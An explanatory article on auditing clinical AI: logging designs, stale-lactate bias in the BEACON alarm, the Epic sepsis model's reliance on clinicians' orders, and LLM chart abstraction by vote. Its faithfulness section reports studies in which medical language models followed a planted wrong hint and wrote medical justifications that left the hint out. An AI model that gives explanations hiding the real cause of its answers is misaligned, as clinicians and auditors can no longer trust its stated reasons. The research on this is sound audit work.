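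Any change in the data produces a different hash, so an engineer could recompute it from what the pointers now return and, if it no longer matches, warn the reviewer that the chart has changed. But the engineer could not read the old value directly from the hash. Wu and colleagues call the stored context reproducible, which would be true only if the hospital also kept the original data somewhere. Adding the values themselves to the record would fix the problem with little extra effort.

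Hashes are more useful before an action than after it. Wu and colleagues gave the checker 300 proposals tied to an out-of-date version of the patient's data, and it caught every one. Such a check just before the first injection might have stopped the enoxaparin, since the 2.3 had arrived by then. Wu and colleagues planted these faults themselves in synthetic and retrospective records, and they warn that the results do not show how well the checker would catch naturally occurring errors. None of their test transactions reached approval, so they did not test how ClinGuard approves and carries out a step.

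The same tests show that a missing item can be ambiguous. Neither dataset contained the screening form for any patient, so in the synthetic one, the rule for missing documents fired on all 200 unaltered proposals, including any for patients who might have had the form in real life. The records correctly listed the form as missing, but this reflected a gap in the dataset.

ClinGuard also protects its records against later editing. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Wu and colleagues admit that an insider with enough access could cut off the end of the chain or replace both the log and the tool that verifies it. They therefore call for regularly publishing the latest hash to an outside witness, using storage that nobody can overwrite, and giving the institution's overseers a read-only copy. These measures help a reviewer trust that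 the log is the original, but they don't detect a creatinine value that was already wrong when it was logged.

MedLog and ClinGuard differ in what happens when logging fails. Noori and colleagues want MedLog to run in the background so that it never delays an alert or a treatment, which means an output can reach a doctor without leaving a complete record. ClinGuard does not authorise any action it cannot log. This guarantees a record of every action that goes through it, but a logging failure would halt the work. That delay may be tolerable for a nursing home referral but would be harder to defend for a sepsis alarm.

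### What the clinician saw and did

The reviewer also needs to know what was on the screen. The dosing program might have written "based on a creatinine of 1.1 from yesterday morning", while the ordering screen showed only the drug and dose and put the rest behind a link. If the log records the full output but not what the screen showed, the doctor looks careless for ignoring the age of the result, though the doctor may never have seen it.

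MedLog's documents are not quite consistent about what the output record contains. The paper defines the outputs field as output meant for human users, while the Zitnik Lab specification describes the matching message as content shown to a user. The difference matters in cases like the New York pilot, where the hospital's software could display its prediction that a patient would miss an appointment in three places, one of them optional. A record of the prediction does not show which of these a scheduler had open. For audit, a hospital would do better to store the text as displayed, or at least the version of the screen, along with the time someone opened it.

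The record should also show whether the doctor accepted, changed or rejected the dose, when they did so, and ideally why. MedLog puts the doctor's actions in the outcomes field and their opinions in the feedback field. The hospital's ordinary chart logs can show which pages the doctor opened afterwards.

Such information was incomplete in the tetanus pilot, where clinicians annotated about a third of the records (1,105 of 3,406). The system classed an alert as "handled" if it prompted an interaction and "ignored" if it did not. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired of alerts, unsure what the alerts meant, or already aware that the patient was deteriorating. Only the last explanation would reassure an auditor, who cannot determine from the log which one applies. The alerts also went to a study doctor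 who was not treating the patients, so the responses provide little evidence of how alerts affect care.

Even when a doctor's action is clear, the reason for it may not be. A doctor who orders enoxaparin 70 mg at 09:20 may have followed the program or worked out the same standard dose without looking at it. Noori and colleagues recommend recording how strong the evidence is for each link between an output and what followed. A doctor's statement that they relied on the program is much better evidence than an order placed five minutes after the program's output.

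### Privacy and retention

A useful log contains a lot of identifiable patient data and shows how individual staff behave. Noori and colleagues want hospitals to protect it like the chart, with encryption, restricted access and a record of who reads it. They also suggest keeping the outputs that influence care in the chart and storing only pointers to them in MedLog, so that MedLog stays outside the legal medical record.

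In the United States, patients generally have a right to see the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, and this separation may make the log harder to obtain by placing it outside that set. The same paper proposes that patients who download their health data should also receive their MedLog records, so this effect seems unintended. Developers worry that a large collection of inputs and outputs could help a competitor imitate their model.

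The main argument for keeping less is the volume of data, which Noori and colleagues estimate at gigabytes to terabytes a day for one hospital. They suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, then only for a sample of cases or for those that look risky. The hospital could keep summaries for years and delete the detail sooner. But a patient may complain months after a bleed, when only the summary is left, so the retention period should reflect how long complaints and investigations take as well as any legal minimum.

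### What sampling costs an auditor

Sampling is most harmful when someone needs one particular case. If a hospital keeps a random 5% of its detailed records, there is a 95% chance that the enoxaparin record is gone when the pharmacist asks for it. Complete records are even rarer if a system has several steps and the hospital samples each step separately. At 10% per step, only one in a thousand runs of a three-step system would keep all its steps, a problem the hospital can avoid by sampling whole runs.

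Keeping records of only the risky cases would probably have failed here too. At 09:15 the program had a normal creatinine result and recommended the labelled dose, so nothing would have marked the record as worth keeping. Data showing the danger appeared at 09:40, but the program never received them. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that selecting cases by risk favours those that someone already recognises as unusual, and can miss faults that develop slowly.

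The tetanus pilot had a related gap. The system created a record only when the model estimated a probability of severe disease above 50%, so a reviewer can study its false alarms, but the log has no record of patients who got worse without an alert. Logging will also miss a doctor's use of a chatbot on a personal phone, whatever the settings.

A random sample works better for finding recurring errors, as long as they are common. The New York pilot logged about 2.9 million predictions of missed appointments. In the evening, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their appointment, but 58.5% did. Only 2,122 of the records were for evening appointments, so a 1% sample of about 29,000 records would have included only about 21 of them, too few to measure the error with any confidence.

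For many programs, the inputs are so small that a hospital has little need to store only a sample. The New York model uses 22 variables. Even at a generous kilobyte per record, snapshots for all 2.9 million predictions would take about 3 gigabytes. A dosing program needs only a few numbers with their times, and a hospital could keep those for every patient. Scans, continuous waveforms and the long traces of language models are far larger, so a hospital has to choose whether to keep all of them or only a sample.

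## Intensive care alerts in Bern: complete records and a misleading score

The intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern recorded every prediction from an alarm system called BEACON, whether or not an alarm followed. Noori and colleagues used these records to find a fault that staff could not see at the bedside. BEACON tended to give lower risk scores when a patient's last laboratory result was old, even if the patient was about to deteriorate. A clinician could have read many records one at a time without noticing this pattern.

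### What BEACON predicts

BEACON has two models, one for circulatory failure and one for respiratory failure. The first predicts a lactate level above 2 mmol/L together with either low blood pressure or the use of drugs that support the heart and blood vessels. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. A bedside monitor can measure blood pressure continuously, but someone has to draw blood for a lactate test, so the latest result may be many hours old.

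The circulation model turns 25 clinical variables into almost 600 features that summarise the values over time. It then combines the features through a series of decision trees. A clinician could not check the result by hand the way they could check a points score.

The pilot ran for 114 days and covered 212 patients with a median age of 68. BEACON updated its predictions every five minutes, which produced 223,840 records, or about 1,056 per patient. The pilot was part of a randomised trial testing whether the alerts reduce deaths and organ failure, and it included only patients whose doctors received alerts.

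### A burst of alarms on admission

Staff reported that BEACON often raised alarms just after a patient arrived, and in the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The average patient had about 88 hours of records, so an even spread would have put only about 1% of alarms in that hour.

Some clustering is understandable, because new patients are often unstable and BEACON has little data on them. The alarm rule may also contribute, because after each alarm BEACON silences further ones for a set period, or longer if the patient stays at high risk. But the early alarms did not identify the patients in most danger, since they were about as common among patients who remained stable (17.4 per 100 patient-hours) as among those who later developed organ failure (16.4).

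The team therefore stopped sending doctors alerts during a patient's first hour in intensive care. This probably withheld some correct warnings too, although doctors already watch new patients closely then.

Here clinicians noticed the recurring problem themselves, and the log showed how large it was. But they had no similar clue about the effect of old results.

### How an old result lowered the score

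Noori and colleagues took 8,718 records from 72 patients, all from the eight hours before the patient's circulation failed, and grouped them by the age of the latest lactate result. The mean predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. All of these patients were within eight hours of circulatory failure, so the scores in the second group were far too low.

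The researchers conclude that BEACON partly uses test orders as a sign that doctors are worried. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient looks unwell, so having a recent result is informative whatever its value. Suppose circulation failed in 20 of every 100 patients in the training data with a recent lactate and in 2 of every 100 without one. A model could then make fairly good predictions from the age of the result alone. It would do worst when an alarm is most useful, because nobody would have ordered a test for a patient whose deterioration had gone unnoticed.

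On the ward, the score might drift down simply because time was passing. Noori and colleagues warn that clinicians may find the decline reassuring even when the patient has not improved.

BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem but underestimated it in offline testing. Hyland and colleagues, who had described the circulation model in earlier work, altered their test data to simulate measurements at regular intervals and found only a minor effect. However, they had classed moments with no lactate or blood pressure measurement as ambiguous and left them out of training and testing. Laboratory results are out of date at those moments, so the test excluded most of the situations in which the fault appears.

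The exclusion also left BEACON with little or no training on patients with very old lactate results, so some of the low scores may be poor guesses about unfamiliar inputs rather than the result of a learned link between testing and concern. The score would be misleading in either case, but a developer might need a different fix for each.

The figures of 0.18 and 0.01 are averages for different groups of records, so they do not show how far one patient's score would fall if only the age of the lactate result changed. Doctors who wait 22 hours to repeat a lactate test often have a reason, such as steady blood pressure and a normal last result, and those inputs would lower the score anyway. Noori and colleagues also mapped the scores by lactate value and age together, which accounts for differences in lactate value but not in blood pressure or treatment. To measure the effect in one patient,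 an engineer would have to replay a recorded prediction, changing only the age of the lactate result.

The sample is also small, and the groups with the oldest results may contain few of the 72 patients. BEACON's definition of circulatory failure requires a raised lactate, so a patient whose lactate nobody measured could get worse without counting as a case. The analysis may therefore have missed some of the patients for whom the fault mattered most.

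### What one record could show

In a hypothetical case, a woman's circulation fails at 11:00. A reviewer opens the record from 06:00 and finds a predicted risk of 0.01 and a normal lactate of 1.2 mmol/L. If the screen also shows that the lactate result is 23 hours old, the reviewer can see that BEACON lacked current information and ask why nobody had repeated the test. Without the age, the lactate looks current and reassuring. In Bern, the researchers calculated the age of each result afterwards.

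Even with the result's age shown, the reviewer could not tell that the age had lowered the score, because a normal lactate and a steady blood pressure would seem to explain a risk of 0.01. The Bern team also logged an importance score for each variable, which might have provided a hint. But the influence of an old result could be spread across many of the 600 features, and a post hoc ranking may not accurately reflect how the model works.

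To find the pattern, the researchers had to:

1. calculate the age of the latest lactate for every record;
2. find out whether the patient's circulation failed within the next eight hours;
3. group the records by the age of the lactate;
4. compare the mean predicted risk across the groups.

With a good screen, a clinician could see how old a patient's lactate measurement was and what happened to that patient. Revealing the fault requires a comparison across groups, which needs pooled records and an analyst. The analyst must also account for repeated records from the same patient. The 72 patients contributed an average of 121 records each, so a few patients with long stays could dominate a simple count.

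Reviewers also probably would not have chosen the right cases, because a falling score sets off no alarm. A log limited to high scores, like the one in the tetanus pilot, would have contained none of these records.

Once an analyst has found such a fault, the hospital could describe it in the model documentation and show the age of the lactate measurement next to the score. A clinician reviewing the 06:00 record would then know to distrust the score of 0.01.

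The Bern team looked for other recurring errors by measuring how well the models ranked patients. The AUROC they used is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the event higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For circulatory failure, the AUROC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men, a difference that a reviewer could not detect from a single woman's record. For respiratory failure, it fell from 0.97 in patients under 50 to 0.82 in those aged 65 or over.

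Pooled figures can also mislead. The researchers tracked the gap between the sexes in 18-day periods. In early February 2026 it jumped to 0.311, briefly crossing their warning threshold, and then shrank. They concluded that the small number of patients in each period probably caused the jump.

### Whether alarms led to more testing

BEACON may also affect how often staff test lactate, which it depends on. After a circulatory alarm, staff took a lactate sample within four hours in 74% of cases, compared with 60% in control periods chosen at random from the same patients' stays. After adjustment for the time since the previous test, the hazard ratio was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), meaning that at any given moment in the window a test was about 84% more likely after an alarm. The researchers used only alarms that followed at least eight hours without one, to isolate the effect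 of a new warning.

Doctors may have ordered the tests to check the alarm. Or a patient's falling blood pressure might have both set off the alarm and worried the doctor, who would have ordered the tests anyway. Noori and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing these data with periods when BEACON ran without showing its alarms to doctors would help.

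If the alarms do prompt tests, the fault could reinforce itself. A low score might reassure staff, who would then order fewer tests, and the score would fall further as the last result aged. The pilot does not establish that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to be wary of judging BEACON from its log alone, because its scores may affect the staff decisions that affect its inputs.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

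Researchers had already raised a similar concern about a much more widely used product. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The original Epic Sepsis Model used a form of logistic regression, adding up weighted inputs to produce a score from 0 to 100. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis.

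In 2021 Karandeep Singh, who later co-wrote the MedLog paper, and colleagues published an independent test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared its scores with later diagnoses in 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

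Singh attributed much of the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. The developers identified cases from billing codes and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh thought this definition was not the one that matters to patients, but did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong.

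Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested directly whether the model relied on clinicians' orders, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance.

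Part of that last fall occurred because earlier predictions are harder, as the model has less data. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, so reliance on orders probably accounts for only some of the decline. The results still suggest that the Epic model gave little warning before doctors had begun to act.

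In principle, a reviewer could have learned more from one Epic score than from one BEACON score. The original Epic model had fixed coefficients, so a screen could have shown how many points an antibiotic order had added, and the reviewer could have seen that this patient's score depended on the doctor's own suspicion. But Kamran and colleagues had to compare thousands of stays to establish how poorly the model performed without such orders, which a single score could not show.

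A model that relies on doctors' suspicions might still be useful as a reminder. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported from a randomised study that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings. The alerts also went to pharmacists, which may have contributed. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

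### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, as BEACON does, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition, which a spokesperson described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* as the best one for the new model. The usual way of applying Sepsis-3 to hospital records still depends on clinicians' behaviour, because it identifies a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and so would miss a patient whose sepsis nobody treated.

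The new version performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in a study of 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when the study counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. False alarms remained common. At a threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

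The hospitals in this study were already using the alerts, which might have influenced the orders that define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians during 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. Wong and colleagues found a drop of no more than 0.02 under a similar restriction. Dutta and colleagues' measure of precision rose as the AUROC fell, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the information available to the model. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the new version relies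 on lactate orders.

This model's scores can also be unreliable in the first hour, because they vary too much when the patient has no blood count yet. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded those scores, which left 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan without a usable prediction before they met the sepsis criteria.

Local training also makes review harder. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would have raised an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A reviewer would need to know how the hospital had trained its copy, where it had set the threshold and which version it was using. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 still had the original.

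## Sepsis reporting in San Diego: logged prompts and a language model's stated reasons

BEACON and Epic's models produce scores, whereas the language model at UC San Diego Health reads patients' notes and answers set questions about them. A reviewer can therefore check each answer against the question and the notes. This is probably the easiest of the four MedLog pilots for a clinician to audit. But the model also writes out its reasoning, which is much harder to audit when a model gives medical advice.

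Hospitals report how well they treat severe sepsis and septic shock to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, using a measure called SEP-1. Each case takes 63 steps to assess and passes or fails as a whole. Staff have traditionally assessed cases by reading the chart, which they call abstraction. In June 2025 San Diego made an automated system part of its routine reporting. The system collects data and notes from the patient's record, searches the notes for relevant passages and prompts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SEP-1 questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small language model that Meta publishes for anyone to run.

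Noori and colleagues logged the system for 89 days. The pilot included 60 patients, but the system called the language model for only 48 of them, presumably because other data in the record settled the remaining 12 cases. All 3,766 records come from those 48 patients and cover 17 questions.

Each record has all nine MedLog fields. The input should be a SEP-1 question with a section of the patient's notes, and the output is the model's answer.

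### Seven answers and a vote

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The San Diego system therefore runs each prompt seven times and takes the most common answer as final. Since 3,766 is 538 times seven, the log seems to hold 538 final answers, or about 11 per patient.

Noori and colleagues measured consistency by comparing all 21 possible pairs of the seven answers. If six answers are "yes" and one is "no", 15 pairs match, so agreement is 71%. A split of four to three gives 43%. Mean agreement across all combinations of patient and question was 95.4%, and in 83.6% of the combinations, all seven answers matched.

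| What the model had to determine | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the patient was pregnant | 100% |
| Whether the patient refused treatment | 98.9% |
| Where the patient went on discharge | 98.9% |
| Whether the patient was in a clinical trial | 98.8% |
| Whether a note showed that the patient had already left | 90.0% |
| Whether the patient had severe sepsis | 88.4% |
| Whether the patient had an infection | 86.4% |

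Agreement was highest where the chart usually states the answer and lowest where the model had to interpret free text. The two questions about discharge show the difference. A chart often names the place a patient went to, such as a nursing facility, but to decide whether a note describes a discharge, the model has to distinguish leaving the hospital from moving to another ward or going for a procedure. It gave conflicting answers to this second question at least once for 36.6% of the patients it assessed.

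A split vote is useful to an auditor because it marks an answer that a person should check. The log has to keep all seven answers for this to work, since the winning answer alone doesn't show whether the vote was seven to nothing or four to three.

An engineer who reruns the recorded prompt may get a different answer by chance, so it would take a series of reruns to show that the answer had really changed. An answer chosen by vote can also come with up to seven different written arguments, none of which describes the vote.

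### Agreement and accuracy

High agreement doesn't mean that the answers are right. A program that always answered "no" to the pregnancy question would score 100% for agreement. It would also be right about nearly everyone in this group, which had a median age of 64 and included 28 men, but it would miss the one patient for whom the question mattered. Developers can also set a model's randomness to zero, and then all seven answers should match whether or not they are correct.

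Voting corrects random errors but makes consistent ones worse. If each of seven answers to a yes-or-no question independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If a confusing style of note lowers each answer's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 29% of the time. In practice the seven answers are not independent, because they come from the same model reading the same text. If the search missed the note that mentions an infection, all seven are likely to be wrong.

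The measure also covers only one section of the notes at a time. An emergency doctor might write "likely pneumonia" and a specialist might rule it out the next day. If the model read each note with perfect consistency, the agreement score would be 100% even though its answers for the two notes conflict.

Noori and colleagues say in their discussion that the San Diego records were used to test whether error patterns and the quality of abstraction differed between groups of patients. They report no results of such a test. Agreement between runs could not reveal errors, because finding them requires comparing the system's answers with a careful human reading.

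Noori and colleagues do not report that comparison for the pilot, but an earlier study at the same hospital does. In *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (2024), Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues compared an automated SEP-1 reporting system with manual abstraction. The two agreed in 90 of 100 cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI's emerging role in hospital quality reporting*. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. The study also predates the system's routine use, so its result may not hold for the version logged in the pilot.

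The human abstractors make mistakes too, so 90% agreement with them is not the same as 90% accuracy. Boussina and colleagues attribute inconsistency in hospital quality measures to "poor interrater reliability", meaning that two people reading the same chart often reach different answers. A fair test would have experts settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the software.

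Under all-or-nothing scoring, even a low error rate matters. If a case needed all 17 questions and the system was right on each of them 99% of the time, it would get every answer right in only about 84% of cases. Some, though not all, of the wrong answers would change the final result. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether near-real-time measurement by language models can improve a hospital's SEP-1 performance. If staff see the answers that quickly, they could act on a wrong one while the patient is still on the ward.

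### Checking an answer against the note

Suppose one logged question is whether a note documents an infection. The note says "right lower lobe pneumonia, starting ceftriaxone", and the model answers yes. A nurse or doctor can read that sentence and agree within a minute, without knowing anything about language models. Reviewers who disagree can consult the measure's written rules on what counts. At two minutes each, one person could check all 538 voted answers in about 18 hours.

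An answer of "no infection" takes longer to check because there is no sentence to point to as evidence, so the reviewer has to read the rest of the chart to be sure. This reading is more important because the model receives only the passages that the system's search returned, and an answer that fits those passages can still be wrong about the patient. A log that lists which notes the system searched and which passages it passed on would let a reviewer tell whether the search missed a relevant passage or the model misread one.

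The log should also keep the text of the passages, because a pointer to a note has the same weakness as a pointer to a creatinine result.

In this kind of work, reviewers can largely ignore the model's stated reasons. The reasons may help them find the right sentence in the note, but they can check the answer against the note itself. They may even find a recurring fault without the reasons. For example, a model might answer yes to the infection question whenever a note mentions antibiotics. Reviewers could discover this by checking its answers for patients who received antibiotics only to prevent infection during surgery.

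### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

For advice about diagnosis or treatment, by contrast, the chart may contain no sentence that settles whether the advice is right, so a reviewer is more likely to rely on the reasons the model gives. Many systems, including San Diego's, prompt the model to write out its steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers test whether such text is faithful by changing something in the question or the text and observing the effect.

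The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers planted a cause for the models' answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models first answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%.

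The hint had changed most of these answers, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned it. Claude's explanations did so in about half of the cases (51%), and the other two models' almost never did. The researchers detected mentions with a keyword search, which could have missed subtle ones. The remaining explanations gave medical arguments for a wrong answer without mentioning the hint that had prompted it. Although Claude disclosed the hints more often, it followed the wrong ones about as often as the other models did.

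Charts contain statements similar to the false hints in these exam questions, such as a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, although the questions are artificial and the models' training encourages them to follow instructions. Afolabi and colleagues also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that tested medical answers under seven kinds of hint. No model combined high performance with safe handling of the hints.

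A different kind of bias had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The models chose B no more than 2% of the time. Earlier work had found that the position of answers could sway language models, so newer models may be less susceptible, or the questions may have been too easy to reveal the bias.

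Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether each stated reason affected the answer. They told the models to support every step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The researchers took this as a sign that the models often justify answers after the fact.

That result is weaker than it sounds. One of Afolabi and colleagues' questions describes a baby with recurrent infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A good doctor would recognise the rare inherited disease even without being told about the silver hair, but could still honestly list the hair as a reason. The researchers accept that removing one passage at a time misses reasons that work together. They also emphasise that blanking a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher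 rate than it spoiled right ones. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues edited clinical facts in exam questions and checked both the models' reasoning text and their answers. They made edits such as changing a patient's age, turning "mild" into "severe" or reversing whether a patient had a fever. In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, the reasoning text did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same answer.

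Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. The concern is that the text did not mention the new fact. In some cases this omission can be innocent, because a doctor who reads that a patient is 70 instead of 40 may consider the age, decide that it makes no difference and not mention it.

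Xu and colleagues ran two further tests that do not depend on what the text mentions. In the first, they deleted, altered or reordered steps in the models' reasoning and had the models continue from there. Across 14 models, including three commercial ones, the median change in accuracy was about zero. In the second, nine open models answered without writing any reasoning, and the median model did about as well as when it reasoned in writing. Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same name and size as San Diego's model, scored 12 points lower with written reasoning than when it answered directly. Reading a chart is a different task from answering an exam question, so the hospital might not see the same effect, but it could easily run the same comparison on its own abstractions.

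The two clinicians looked at 75 answers that had changed after an edit and agreed that 10 of the new answers were harmful. In one, the model changed its rating of a patient with signs of sepsis to non-urgent after the researchers changed the patient's demographic details.

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did drive it. Decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the result. Their tests mostly show that the reasoning is decorative, while Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, which used hints, comes closer to showing unfaithfulness.

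Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and newer models have since succeeded the commercial ones they tested. Researchers also know little about how a medical model's written reasons relate to its internal computation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a 2026 review of scoring methods, calls faithfulness the clearest gap and identifies no clinical study that compares a model's internal workings with its text.

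*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that models reason inconsistently across clinically similar cases, a problem that diagnostic accuracy does not reveal. A reviewer who reads a sensible argument in one record therefore cannot assume that the model will apply it to the next similar patient.

### A sound reason or the real cause

Suppose a model advises admitting a man with chest pain, citing a raised troponin (a blood test for heart damage) and changes on his electrocardiogram. A cardiologist would accept those reasons, but the model's input also included a referral letter that said "probable heart attack, please admit", and that sentence may have produced the advice. If so, the stated reasons would be clinically sound but not the cause of the advice. If the next patient had the same test results but a letter that said "probable indigestion", the model might advise sending him home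 and give equally fluent reasons.

An auditor may not always need to know what caused an output, just as a peer reviewer may not always need to know what caused a doctor's decision. The first audit question is whether the output was acceptable given what was known. To answer it, the cardiologist only has to compare the man's results with a guideline. The model's reasons save some time, but the cardiologist could reach the same verdict from the input snapshot alone.

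The snapshot is also better evidence than the model's stated reasons of whether the system received the right information. The stated reasons can still help: if they cite a normal troponin and the chart shows a raised one, the reviewer has cause to suspect the data feed or a misreading. A result missing from the stated reasons is weaker evidence of a problem, because a model may receive a result and never mention it.

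A sound reason is not enough to answer the third question, whether the output depended on the right things. In the hint experiment, the explanations cited medical facts while the answers depended on a planted sentence. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* likewise treats faithfulness as separate from correctness and completeness, and warns against scoring them together.

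A hospital can count an AI system's recurring errors without knowing what caused them, but it needs to know the cause to prevent more errors or predict which patients they will affect. If a patient was wrongly discharged because of the referral letter, and staff responded by changing how the system displays troponin, the errors would continue.

Questioning the model afterwards, as a committee might question a doctor, does not establish what caused its decision. The answer is newly generated text, possibly from a later version of the model, and the reviewer has no more reason to trust it than the original explanation.

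### Links to guidelines and studies

Some systems support their advice with links to guidelines or research. Alu (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, proposes a system in which every claim must trace back to a source in a curated library. A log would record the inputs, the passages the system retrieved and the steps it took. Nobody has yet built or tested this design, and Alu lists citation accuracy among the problems to solve.

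When a model's output links to a guideline, a clinician can check that the guideline exists, that the output describes it accurately and that it covers patients like this one. For instance, the output might cite a trial in adults to support a dose for a child, and a paediatrician who opened the link would notice. These checks don't require an engineer, and they help the clinician judge whether the advice was acceptable.

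However, a correct citation does not show that the patient's details were right. The enoxaparin program could have linked to the drug's label and quoted it accurately but still recommended double the labelled dose, because it used an outdated creatinine result. A link also does not show which sources the model left out. If two guidelines disagree and the model cites one, a reviewer who opens only that link may never learn of the other.

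Guidelines change, so a link to one can mislead, just as a pointer to the chart can. A reviewer who follows the link a year later may find a new edition and fault advice that matched the old one. The log should therefore store the edition and the passage itself, which is usually short.

Alu describes an evaluation of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions with references, in which doctors rated its answers as clear, relevant and well supported. These ratings do not show that the sources shaped the answers. Alu distinguishes between systems that add references after writing an answer and the proposed design, which would restrict the model to reasoning from the retrieved passages. The restriction would probably help, but the model could still answer from what it learned in training and cite a passage that happens to agree. The log would show which passages the model received.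 To find out whether a passage affected the answer, an engineer would have to remove it and run the question again.

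## Decision2Care: replaying a diagnosis step by step

Decision2Care, a research system from Bao and colleagues, works up an emergency patient in about two seconds. That is fast enough for a reviewer to remove a finding and rerun the case during a review to test what a decision depended on. The system does not write out its decisions as text, so the reviewer gets no stated reasons, though such reasons might not have reflected how it reached the decision.

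### Questions with a fixed list of answers

Decision2Care has two parts. A decision model called Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, reads the patient's record so far and gives a probability for every permitted answer to a question. A controller, which is software with fixed rules, then acts on those probabilities. For a question with a list of options, such as which step to take next, the controller takes the most probable one. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, it acts when the probability of yes is at least 0.5.

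In each round of a work-up, the controller picks an examination, a set of laboratory tests, a scan, a check of the patient's usual medicines, or the final diagnosis. It fetches the results from the chart and adds them to the record for the next round. Once it picks the final diagnosis, Jev works down the International Classification of Diseases from chapter to specific code. An average case takes 233 questions, far more than a reviewer would want to read, so the reviewer needs a screen that picks out the important ones.

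Jev only scores options that its designers have listed, so it can't invent a test or choose an option they left out. It can still choose badly from the list.

### A clot in the lung after a gallbladder operation

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The cause was a pulmonary embolism, which doctors often miss and can easily overlook if they stop at the first plausible diagnosis. Bao and colleagues followed the probabilities through the work-up:

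| Evidence so far | Probability of pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|
| History alone | 0.05 |
| After the abdominal CT scan | 0.45 |
| After the chest CT scan | 0.96 |

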